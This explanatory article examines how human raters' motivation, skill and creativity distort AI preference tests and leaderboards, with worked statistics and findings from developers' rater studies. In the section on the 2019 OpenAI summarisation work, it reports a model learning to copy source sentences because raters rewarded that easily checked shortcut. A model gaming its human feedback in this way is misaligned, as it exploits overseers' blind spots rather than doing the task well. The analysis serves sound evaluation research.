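# Reliability of human evaluators in AI preference tests: how rater motivation, skill and creativity change the results

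## What a preference test is and where the rater enters it

A preference test evaluates AI models by having a person compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers also call it an A/B test. The person, called the rater, may be a crowdworker (someone who does short paid tasks through an online platform), a specialist, an employee of the company that built the model, or a visitor to a public website. Thousands of these choices produce a ranking of the models.

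These tests exist because much of what people want from a language model, such as a letter of condolence, has no answer key that a program could use to mark it. Marks out of ten are hard to compare between raters because people use such scales differently. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper behind the best-known public test, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose head-to-head votes because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across a large crowd and a comparison doesn't need one.

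The most visible use of the votes is the public leaderboard, but developers also use them to choose between versions of their own models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies put unreleased variants on its voting site under codenames, and the votes can influence which variants go forward. Researchers also use the votes to check LLM judges, language models that replace human raters because they are fast and cheap. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), for example, scored six such judges by how often they matched 600 human verdicts. Any fault in the human verdicts then affects the judges' scores.

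### One vote, step by step

Arena, the website that began as Chatbot Arena, runs the test publicly. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one of the answers. The site then reveals both names and draws new models for the next request. In the design that Chiang and colleagues described, an undecided visitor could keep talking to the same pair, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Votes from people who already know which model is which do not count towards the ranking.

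Developers run much the same test in private, with hired raters. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, collected about 6,000 comparisons this way at the AI company Anthropic, typically three to five per conversation. They randomised which model appeared as "A" and which as "B", in case raters favoured one position. They also slowed the faster model's text to match the slower one's, so that raters could not identify the models by speed.

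The rater steers the conversation as well as judging it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the rater repeatedly writes a message and then chooses the more helpful and honest of two replies. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, so early choices affect what the rater compares later.

### From votes to a score

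If model X wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model Y, its win rate against Y is 64%. That is the whole result when there are only two models, but fifty models form 1,225 possible pairs. Raters compare some pairs often and others hardly ever, and a table of win rates doesn't give an obvious order.

The Bradley-Terry model solves this by giving each model a single score. If X has score x and Y has score y, the probability that X wins a vote is

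P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. In practice, software starts with the votes and searches for the scores that make them most probable.

Elo scores, familiar from chess, are the same thing on a different scale. For a lead of D points,

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is 0.64. A lead of 200 points means winning 76%, and equal scores mean 50%.

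Gaps near the top of a leaderboard are much smaller than that. *Arena-Rank*, the post in which LMArena published its ranking code, includes an example computed from votes released in July 2025. The first model scored 1124 and the tenth 1061. On the Elo scale, that 63-point gap means the first model would beat the tenth in about 59% of votes, nine percentage points above chance. Votes cast at random shrink such margins because they pull every win rate towards 50%.

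The same example gives the leader a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1118 to 1131. This interval measures how far the score might move with a fresh batch of similar votes, and it would be just as narrow if every voter had the same bias.

### Three points at which the rater matters

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023) listed difficulties the company had met in testing its own models. It described A/B tests with crowdworkers as the company's main form of human evaluation at the time, and warned that results can vary significantly with who does the evaluating. It named the evaluators' "level of creativity, motivation, and ability to identify potential flaws" as key factors that may influence an assessment. The post gave no measurements of these factors and called for more work on the science of human evaluations.

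A rater's creativity matters when the rater writes the prompt, because only some prompts reveal a difference between two models. Chiang and colleagues showed this by comparing GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, a gap of about 600 Elo points, but only 53% of those on film recommendations, a gap of about 20. An LLM judged the answers, so the difference between topics can't be due to how carefully humans read them. Raters who ask mostly about films will find the two models almost equal. The consequences are more serious in tests of harmlessness, where Anthropic asked crowdworkers to try to provoke harmful answers, because a rater with few ideas can make an unsafe model look safe.

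Motivation matters because reading and checking the answers takes effort. Answers in the early Chatbot Arena data averaged 269 tokens, or around 200 words, so a rater had to read about 400 words to compare two of them. Checking answers takes longer. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to verify answers with a search engine before choosing, each comparison took three to five minutes. A visitor in a hurry can vote within seconds, and that vote has the same weight as a careful one.

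Raters also need skill, because someone who reads every word may still miss an invented reference or a bug in the code. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and observed that the workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking them.

Not every test depends on all three traits. When researchers supply the prompts in advance, the rater only reads and judges the responses, so the rater's creativity doesn't affect the result.

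### Measuring agreement

Most prompts have no official right answer, so researchers usually assess raters by comparing them with one another. Suppose three raters vote on ten items, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one from model X and one from model Y. The third rater skips two items.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | X | X | X | X | X | X | Y | Y | Y | Y |
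| Rater 2 | X | X | X | X | X | Y | Y | Y | Y | X |
| Rater 3 | X | X | Y | X | – | Y | Y | Y | – | X |

Raters 1 and 2 gave the same verdict on eight items, so their percent agreement is 80%. That sounds better than it is, because two people who never looked at the answers would also match quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

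Each of the two raters chose X six times and Y four times. If they had voted at random in those proportions, they would have agreed with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Their observed agreement was 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa depends on the models as well as the raters. Suppose X were far stronger, and each rater had picked it on nine of the ten items while the two still agreed on eight. Percent agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be −0.11. When one model is much stronger, a low kappa is therefore weak evidence that the raters are unreliable.

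Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to the whole table. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, explains, Cohen's kappa handles exactly two raters, while alpha takes any number and tolerates missing votes. It works with disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The table holds 28 votes, 16 for X and 12 for Y. A vote picked at random and a second vote on the same item differ with probability 0.21. If the second vote can come from any item, the probability is 0.51. Alpha is 1 − 0.21/0.51, again about 0.58.

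Real figures are often lower, partly because real raters can also choose a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, five people compared 120 pairs of answers and reached an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, one rater called a tie and another picked an answer. Where both raters picked an answer, kappa averaged 0.68. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore about whether the answers differed enough to pick one. The researchers excluded a sixth rater who agreed less with the rest. Excluding such a rater almost automatically raises the agreement figure, whether that person was careless or had different standards.

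### Error, bias and taste

Raters can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. They can also all agree and be wrong. These cases need different remedies, and an agreement statistic alone is not enough to distinguish them.

The clearest way to see random error is to give the same person the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters chose the same side in a second session in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but the rate is in line with other work. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a 2025 study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language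 tasks.

Ignoring ties, a rater who has an 80% chance of picking the answer they favour each time they compare the same two answers will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two raters with the same leanings would also agree only 68% of the time, so raters can disagree on about a third of the items without differing in opinion. These errors mostly cancel out as votes accumulate, but they still shrink the measured gaps between models.

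Collecting more votes does not remove a bias that raters share. If most of them favour the longer answer, or fail to click the dead link, the result becomes more precise but stays wrong. Agreement may also be high, since the raters make the same mistake. Stanford AIMS Lab makes this point about LLM judges that favour whichever answer comes first, and it applies equally to people. Swapping or randomising the order, as Askell and colleagues did, turns that bias into random noise that averages out. It does not help when no rater can recognise a factual error.

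Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) took samples of comparisons on which raters had split and sorted them by cause. Raters disagreed about how an answer should be laid out, whether a model should have refused a request, and even which of two differently worded refusals was better. For some creative requests, the choice depended on personal taste. Even the graduate students who fact-checked answers for Chiang and colleagues disagreed with each other on 10 to 20% of comparisons, which the paper attributes mostly to prompts with no single correct answer. A single ranking averages over these differences, so its order depends on the tastes of the raters in the pool.

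The three are not always easy to separate. A rater who finds both answers acceptable, on a form with no tie button, has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) treats this forced choice as a source of variation separate from lapses of attention and real differences in interpretation. Raters may also be answering different questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of training models on human votes, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both raters may be consistent, so repeating the items would not reveal the difference. Clearer instructions would help with this kind of disagreement, but not with a real clash of values.

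Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent ratings do not always cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. These figures do not carry over directly to votes between two models, but they show that the least consistent raters can lean in one direction. Removing those raters can therefore change the result as well as its uncertainty, and consistency alone cannot establish which result is better.

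## What careless or unskilled votes do to a win rate

Random votes shrink the measured gap between two models, while errors that most raters miss shift the result in one direction. Simple arithmetic gives the size of each effect and, where extra votes can help, how many are needed. The rates in the worked examples are invented to keep the sums easy.

### Random votes

Suppose model X would win a share p of the votes against model Y if every rater paid attention. In fact only a share q of the votes are informed. The rest are coin flips, and half of those go to X by luck. The test therefore records

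observed win rate = q × p + (1 − q) / 2

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) builds a ranking method on this formula. The method estimates a separate quality parameter, q, for each rater from the votes.

With p at 64% and q at 0.7, the observed rate is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.15, or 59.8%. X's lead drops from 100 Elo points to about 69. The formula is easier to remember in terms of the margin, meaning the distance from 50%:

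observed margin = q × true margin

Here the margin shrinks from 14 percentage points to 9.8. It never changes sign, so X stays ahead unless every single vote is random.

The same q can describe very different groups. Every rater might lose attention on 30% of the items, or 30% of the raters might never read anything while the rest always do. Both groups produce the same win rate if all raters cast equally many votes. The difference matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem, because the idle raters in the second group can be removed.

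Smaller margins take more votes to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that about 2.63/δ² votes, excluding ties, provide a 90% chance of detecting a margin of δ, written as a fraction, at the usual 5% significance level. A margin of 0.14 takes 134 votes. If 30% of votes are random, the margin shrinks to 0.098 and takes 274. The number of votes needed grows as 1/q², where q is the share of votes that aren't random, so 30% random votes roughly double it (1/0.7² is about 2.04) and 50% would quadruple it.

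If someone could identify and delete the coin flips, 192 votes would be enough, because 70% of 192 is about 134. Leaving the coin flips in requires another 82 votes, which accounts for the square.

Careless votes add the most to the number of votes needed in close contests, which already need many. If a model truly wins 55% of the time, proving it takes about 1,050 careful votes, or about 2,150 votes if q is 0.7. Close contests are also fairly common. Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena data, each with at least 200 votes that weren't ties. Six had a margin of ten points or less, and detecting the typical margin among those six takes about 500 votes. These are observed margins, so they already reflect any careless votes visitors cast. Lee concludes that an inconclusive test often means there were too few votes and does not prove that the models are equally good.

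Aczel and colleagues took votes on 28 image-compression models and recomputed the ranking 10,000 times, each time with a fresh sample of the raters, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that ignores rater quality. The right compression model came first in 98.9% of the samples when raters had passed checks of their eyesight and display, but in only 23.6% when raters were unscreened. The rest of the order changed much less, and its correlation with the reference ranking fell from 0.92 to 0.84. These results call for some caution because the raters judged pictures, the checks were about eyesight and equipment more than effort, and Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of rater evaluation and paid for the study.

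Careless votes can also distort the result more than coin flips would, because a hurried rater may save time by picking the longer answer. Suppose Y's answers are longer nine times out of ten, and the 30% of votes that are careless all go to the longer answer. X then wins 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 47.8%, of the votes. It loses even though careful raters prefer it 64% of the time, and collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the wrong result look more certain.

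Some of the unscreened raters in the image study agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. Aczel and colleagues interpret this as systematic disagreement, which may be right for some of them. But the crowdsourced raters made fewer than 40 comparisons each, so many raters who chose at random would also fall below 50% by chance.

### Skimming

A hurried rater may look at every pair briefly and notice only large differences. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a paper on how to pay raters for careful work, describe low effort both as random votes and as a flatter Bradley-Terry curve. The flattened version is

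P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(x − y)))

where x and y are the models' scores and θ runs from 0 (guessing) to 1 (full effort). On the Elo scale, the effect is simply to multiply every lead by θ. With θ at 0.7, a lead of 100 points becomes 70, almost the same as the 69 that random votes produce. The formulas part company when one model is much better than the other.

| True win rate | With random votes (q = 0.7) | With a flattened curve (θ = 0.7) |
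|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 64% | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 68.3% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 88.7% |
| 99% | 84.3% | 96.1% |

If 30% of the votes are random, no model can be expected to win more than 85% of them, however bad its rival is. This caps any measured lead at about 300 Elo points. The flattened curve has no such cap, because raters who skim still notice a very bad response.

For two close models at the top of a leaderboard, it therefore hardly matters which formula is right, because making up for careless votes takes about the same number of extra votes. The choice matters more for catching careless raters. Take a test question on which 99% of attentive raters would give the same verdict. The rater who votes at random 30% of the time gets it wrong about 16% of the time, but the skimmer only about 4%. Easy check questions will therefore fail to catch most skimmers.

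### Uneven carelessness

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) points out that the standard Bradley-Terry model treats all raters as identical and every comparison as equally noisy. Careless voting does little harm to the ranking if it affects all the models alike, because every margin shrinks together, but it can distort the ranking when some models get more of the careless votes than others.

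Say a developer tests models A and B against an older model, C. Attentive raters would prefer A to C 60% of the time and B to C 65% of the time, so B is the better model. But half of the votes on B are random, perhaps because B arrived late and the developer hired a cheaper crowd to test it, or because its answers are so long that raters give up on them. B's observed win rate is then 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.25, or 57.5%, and A appears to be ahead at 60%. In Elo points, B should lead A by 37 but instead trails by 18.

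With more votes from the same crowds, the two win rates converge on 60% and 57.5% and their confidence intervals narrow, until the wrong order looks certain. The order flips when more than a third of B's votes are random and all of A's are careful. If half of A's votes were random too, A's win rate would drop to 55% and the right order would return.

Random votes can shrink the margin in a direct contest between A and B, but they can't reverse it. The reversal depends on comparing the two through C. Leaderboards make many such indirect comparisons, since most pairs of models are rarely tested against each other. Assigning raters to pairs at random helps by spreading the careless ones fairly across models. A site that tests models at different times can't fully randomize this way, because its visitors may change from month to month.

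### Faults that raters miss

Now suppose that all the raters do their best, and that the problem is skill. A polished model writes so well that it wins 60% of votes when nobody notices an error. Unfortunately 40% of its answers contain one. Its plainer rival makes no errors. A rater spots an error with probability s, and on spotting one always votes for the rival. The polished model loses the share of comparisons in which a rater catches an error, which is 0.4s, and wins 60% of the rest:

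win rate = 0.6 × (1 − 0.4s)

The polished model wins 60% of the time if raters never spot errors and 36% if they always do. The two models tie when raters catch about 42% of the errors. Even if everyone works hard and votes honestly, a crowd that catches 20% of the errors will prefer the polished model by 55% to 45%, while specialists who catch 70% will prefer the rival by 57% to 43%.

Since the raters share this bias, the win rate would still be 55% after a million votes. Estimating each rater's quality may not help either if the estimate is based on agreement with the majority, because the one rater who sees the errors would disagree with the others and get a low score.

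More raters can help if they share what they find before voting. Suppose each rater has a 25% chance of spotting an error. If they vote without sharing, the polished model wins 54% of the time. If three raters check each answer independently and then tell one another about any error, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, and the polished model's win rate falls to 46%. Sharing doesn't help when spotting the error takes knowledge that none of the three has.

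The same arithmetic applies to any influence that pushes some raters in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that raters who spend long shifts reading distressing material may come to favour comforting answers, but they offer no direct evidence that this has happened in preference work. They calculate that if 20% of votes come from raters in that state, and the state adds 15 percentage points to their chance of choosing the comforting answer, the overall win rate moves by 3 points, whatever the number of votes.

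In a test of two equally good models, that shift would produce an observed win rate of 53%. With 1,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 56%, and a sensible developer would call the result inconclusive. With 10,000 votes, it runs from 52% to 54%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that one model is better.

### When a few people cast most of the votes

Confidence intervals like these treat each vote as independent evidence, but votes from the same person are not fully independent, because they share that person's tastes and blind spots. A dataset can easily contain many votes from one person. Bai and colleagues reported that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of their data, and *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) described older language datasets in which a few people had written the vast majority of the examples.

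Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each person casts m votes, a total of N votes is worth only

effective votes = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The symbol ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar one person's votes are to each other. It is 0 if knowing who cast a vote doesn't help predict which way it went, and 1 if each person always votes the same way.

Suppose 20 people cast 500 votes each and ρ is 0.02. In a close contest, this small correlation means that the raters' personal win rates for X typically differ from the average by about seven points, which is a plausible difference in taste. But the divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11, so the 10,000 votes are worth only about 900. The results will show an interval of one point either side of the win rate, when it should be about three.

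More votes from the same 20 people add almost no information. Even a million would be worth just under 1,000 independent votes, because the effective number can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ. Adding people helps much more. If 2,000 people cast five votes each, those 10,000 votes would be worth about 9,300, which is a good reason to cap how much any one rater does. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends giving all raters equal shares of the work, even though the job takes longer once the fast ones reach their limit.

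The ceiling is even lower when a language model does the rating. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

The size of ρ among human raters in preference tests is much less clear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has measured it directly for the people whose votes train language models. Lee found practically no clustering in the Chatbot Arena votes, but grouped the votes by prompt. Visitors rarely send identical prompts, so the result is weak evidence about clustering by person.

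In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own small test of eight language models, which had to sum up the emotion in a sentence with one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model from 1 to 5 on each of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 scores. The usual analysis found a significant difference in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a wider population, none of the 28 differences was significant.

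The three raters disagreed about the models. Dropping one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another. This was partly because one rater gave clearly higher marks to answers with more emojis, while another showed no such preference. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters on the same sentences, and that with only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough.

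The raters gave marks out of five, and their averages ranged from 2.86 for the strictest to 4.35 for the most generous. Head-to-head votes would have removed this difference in strictness, because people only choose between two answers, but the raters would still have disagreed over which models were better.

### What even careful votes assume

So far we have treated the votes of attentive, skilled raters as the truth that bad votes distort. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) questions that assumption. Most researchers at the time asked crowdworkers to score texts, usually from 1 to 5, and ranked models by average score. The paper uses the economic theory of choice to work out what must be true of a rater for such an average to reflect the rater's preferences.

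The requirements are demanding. The rater's preferences have to be complete and transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A rater who prefers A to B must also still prefer A when a third model supplies the same small share of the responses in both. This last requirement fails easily. A company may prefer A to B, but if the third model sometimes swears at customers, both mixtures are unusable and the company no longer prefers either one.

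Averaging scores across several people also requires them to agree on the best and worst possible answers and to give those answers the same scores. Translators might manage this if given a correct and an incorrect reference text. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think it is impossible for stories, because good stories differ so much.

Even a perfectly consistent rater can give higher scores to the model they like less. Suppose a rater privately values two stories from model X at 2.9 each, and two from model Y at 3.1 and 2.1. X averages 2.9 and Y averages 2.6. But the form accepts only whole numbers, and this rater rounds up. X gets 3 and 3, Y gets 4 and 3, and Y wins by an average of half a point. Collecting more scores for stories like these would not change the result, because the rounding always favours Y.

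Head-to-head votes, which have since become a standard way to compare chatbots, avoid the problem of scales. But a vote records only which answer won, not by how much. Suppose model X writes slightly better letters than Y six times out of ten, but puts an insult in the other four. Careful raters will give X a 60% win rate, though few of them would want to use it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky observe that one person may judge a model by how often it wins and another by its worst answer. A win rate applies the first standard even for people who prefer the second.

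Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's remedy is to have raters read several answers from each model and then ask them how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that one model is the better writer. They tried this on 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, then a leading language model. Earlier research suggested five results that a sound method should find, for example that readers prefer each size of the model to the next smaller one. The direct question produced all five, though one of them only at a lenient 10% significance level. Average scores from 1 to 5 produced two. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculated that 90 people were more than enough for either method and blamed the scores themselves. The experiment is evidence against averaging scores, but it does not show how well a win rate would have done, because they did not test head-to-head votes on the same stories.

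## What AI developers have reported about their own raters

Companies that build language models hired raters years before public leaderboards existed. Several of their papers describe how they chose and paid the raters and how often the raters agreed. Most of these papers are about training models on the raters' votes, so they usually mention such details only in passing.

### Raters who rewarded copying

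In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers used raters' choices between summaries to train a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries about as often (97% and 89%).

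The paper offers two explanations for raters' preference for copied text. The first is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so raters may have been following them. But the researchers thought this could not explain why raters so often rejected the human summaries. They also suspected that some raters looked mainly for copied text, which is quick to check. The model was learning from the votes almost as they arrived, so it might already have trained on a poor rater's choices by the time the quality checks identified that person.

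Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their raters much more closely. New raters received paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing through comparisons. Before seeing the original post and comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

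On summaries from one of the smaller models, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the other 23% of cases can't all have been mistakes by the raters. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Politeness may explain some of that rise, but it suggests that one researcher had often noticed something the other had missed.

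Much of the raters' disagreement also looked like random error. On items that several raters had judged, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. Independent mistakes would produce a similar gain. If each person picks the better answer 83% of the time, two people will agree on about 72% of items, and the majority of three will agree with a fourth on about 78%. Leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement did not improve the model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on the votes.

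### A plateau at 13 billion parameters

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic attributed a surprising result to their raters. They used their roughly 6,000 comparisons mainly to rank five sizes of the same model, from 200 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Scores rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters and then barely changed. The largest model won only 55% of its comparisons with the 13-billion-parameter model, and did no better than that model against smaller ones.

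| Opponent | Win rate of the 13-billion model | Win rate of the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 87% | 84% |
| 800 million | 74% | 75% |
| 3 billion | 66% | 66% |

Askell and colleagues concluded that ratings plateaued between the two largest models because of the raters' training and incentives. They did not believe that the two models were equally capable. The raters were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks. They held the site's "master" qualification, but had received only simple instructions and had an implicit incentive to finish quickly.

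Chance may explain a little of the result. The study had 14 pairings with about 430 comparisons each on average, so the 55% has a margin of error of about five points. But the largest model also failed to pull ahead against any of the three smaller opponents, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

Random votes don't explain much of the leveling off either. The 13-billion-parameter model beat the smallest one 87% of the time, which would have been very unlikely if more than 26% of the votes had been random. Even if 26% were random, correcting for them would give the largest model a win rate of only about 57% over the 13-billion model, compared with about 72% for the 13-billion model over the 3-billion one. If skimming by raters shrank every lead in the same proportion, scores would rise more slowly with size but would not level off.

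Either the raters were worse at telling two good models apart than two poor ones, or there was less difference to find. Hurried raters might do worse with good models if they checked only for fluent, relevant text, which the 13-billion-parameter model may already have written well. Raters who lacked knowledge might also do worse if the larger model's advantage was in facts they couldn't check. In both cases the raters would be at fault, as Askell and colleagues thought, but better pay would help only with haste.

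The raters wrote their own requests and could ask for help with any text-based task. If most of them asked for simple things, the two models may have answered equally well, just as GPT-4's lead over Llama-2 mostly disappeared on requests for film recommendations. In that case, a careful expert would also have split the votes almost evenly.

It is also possible that the largest model was no better at conversation. The paper's automated tests make this less likely, though they don't rule it out. Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 pairs of better and worse answers, and larger models were somewhat better at identifying the better one, but a model that is better at recognising good answers isn't necessarily better at writing them.

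The original votes don't show whether the small preference came from the raters, the prompts or the model. Better-trained raters could partly settle this by judging the same conversations again. If they favoured the largest model much more than 55% of the time, the original raters had missed something. If they also saw little difference, the prompts or the model would be the more likely explanation.

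### Screening by agreement and by writing

By 2022 the two companies were choosing raters quite differently. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own choices. The researchers also scored candidates' replies to delicate requests out of seven and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

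OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%. The screened raters were not necessarily worse, because the test partly selected people for noticing sensitive content, and raters who notice more problems may have more to disagree about. The unscreened raters may also have shared a simple habit, such as choosing the longer answer, which would raise their agreement without improving their judgement.

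Both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. But the largest InstructGPT model won 85% of its direct comparisons with GPT-3, and a gap that large can appear even when many votes are unreliable. The researchers also split their raters into five groups and trained a model on the votes of four groups to predict raters' choices. It predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters it had trained on and 69.6% of the fifth group's, so the groups' preferences were similar.

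At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues chose raters by their writing. They read conversations by the roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had produced most of the data, and kept working with those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that these workers would also be better judges, but did not screen them on their judgments. They also hired raters through Upwork, where hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful conversations, though the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster.

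When Bai and colleagues later checked about 320 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. They called this poor compared with OpenAI's results, but the sample may have been unusually hard. A model trained to predict the workers' choices was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test data. The crowdworkers had also written the requests themselves, so they knew what they wanted, while the researchers had to guess from the conversation.

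The workers' preference for answers with dead links is clearer evidence of a weakness, because Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest.

Bai and colleagues also found smaller gaps between models of different sizes than Askell and colleagues had. Less careful raters would narrow these gaps, and Bai and colleagues mention changes in the workforce as a possible cause. But they say the main difference was that the earlier study used top-p sampling, which restricts each next word to the more likely candidates, and theirs did not. The workers had also grown used to better models. Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their workforce had probably improved over the project, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that the raters had got worse.

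### From crowdworkers to specialists

Anthropic also used more expensive raters. In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview he and Schiefer gave to the magazine *Asterisk*, Bowman said that the projects he had worked on used Anthropic's own staff or Surge, a data-services firm whose raters often had degrees and skilled jobs. Language models could already do many of the quick tasks where imperfect human work was good enough, so the company needed people mainly for careful judgement.

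Bowman described Mechanical Turk as a place where a quarter of people try to do the task, a quarter try to scam you, and many of the rest do something vaguely like the task as fast as possible. If the scammers guessed on every item and the remaining half of workers guessed on half of theirs, half of all votes would be random, and no model could expect to win more than 75% of them. The 87% win rate in the study by Askell and colleagues is above that limit, perhaps because those workers had a special qualification. Bowman's description is an impression from experience, and it may be more accurate for unselected workers.

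By 2025 OpenAI was hiring raters from the occupations whose work they judged. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. A professional read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The main results compare a model's work with a human expert's. The experts recruited for the project had an average of 14 years of experience and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each comparison took more than an hour.

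Even so, agreement between the graders was 70.8%. It was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's and less likely to win. Some disagreement may reflect different priorities, since the paper found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. The graders may also have recognised some models, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

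Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied a harder kind of judgement, whether one proposal for AI safety research is better than another. Their test scores language models by how well the models match experts' preferences, so they needed to know how consistent the experts were. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

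Before the discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. After the discussion, agreement was 49% across all judgements, so discussion alone did not raise it. Agreement was 68% for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about, though that figure comes from only 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the combination of discussion and confidence.

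The final test kept only 92 pairs of proposals, each scored at least two points apart by a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion. To estimate how often other experts would make the same choice, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The proposal with the higher score matched the first researcher's choice 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed 83% of the time. Both figures describe pairs that someone had found clear, and experts would agree much less on a random pair.

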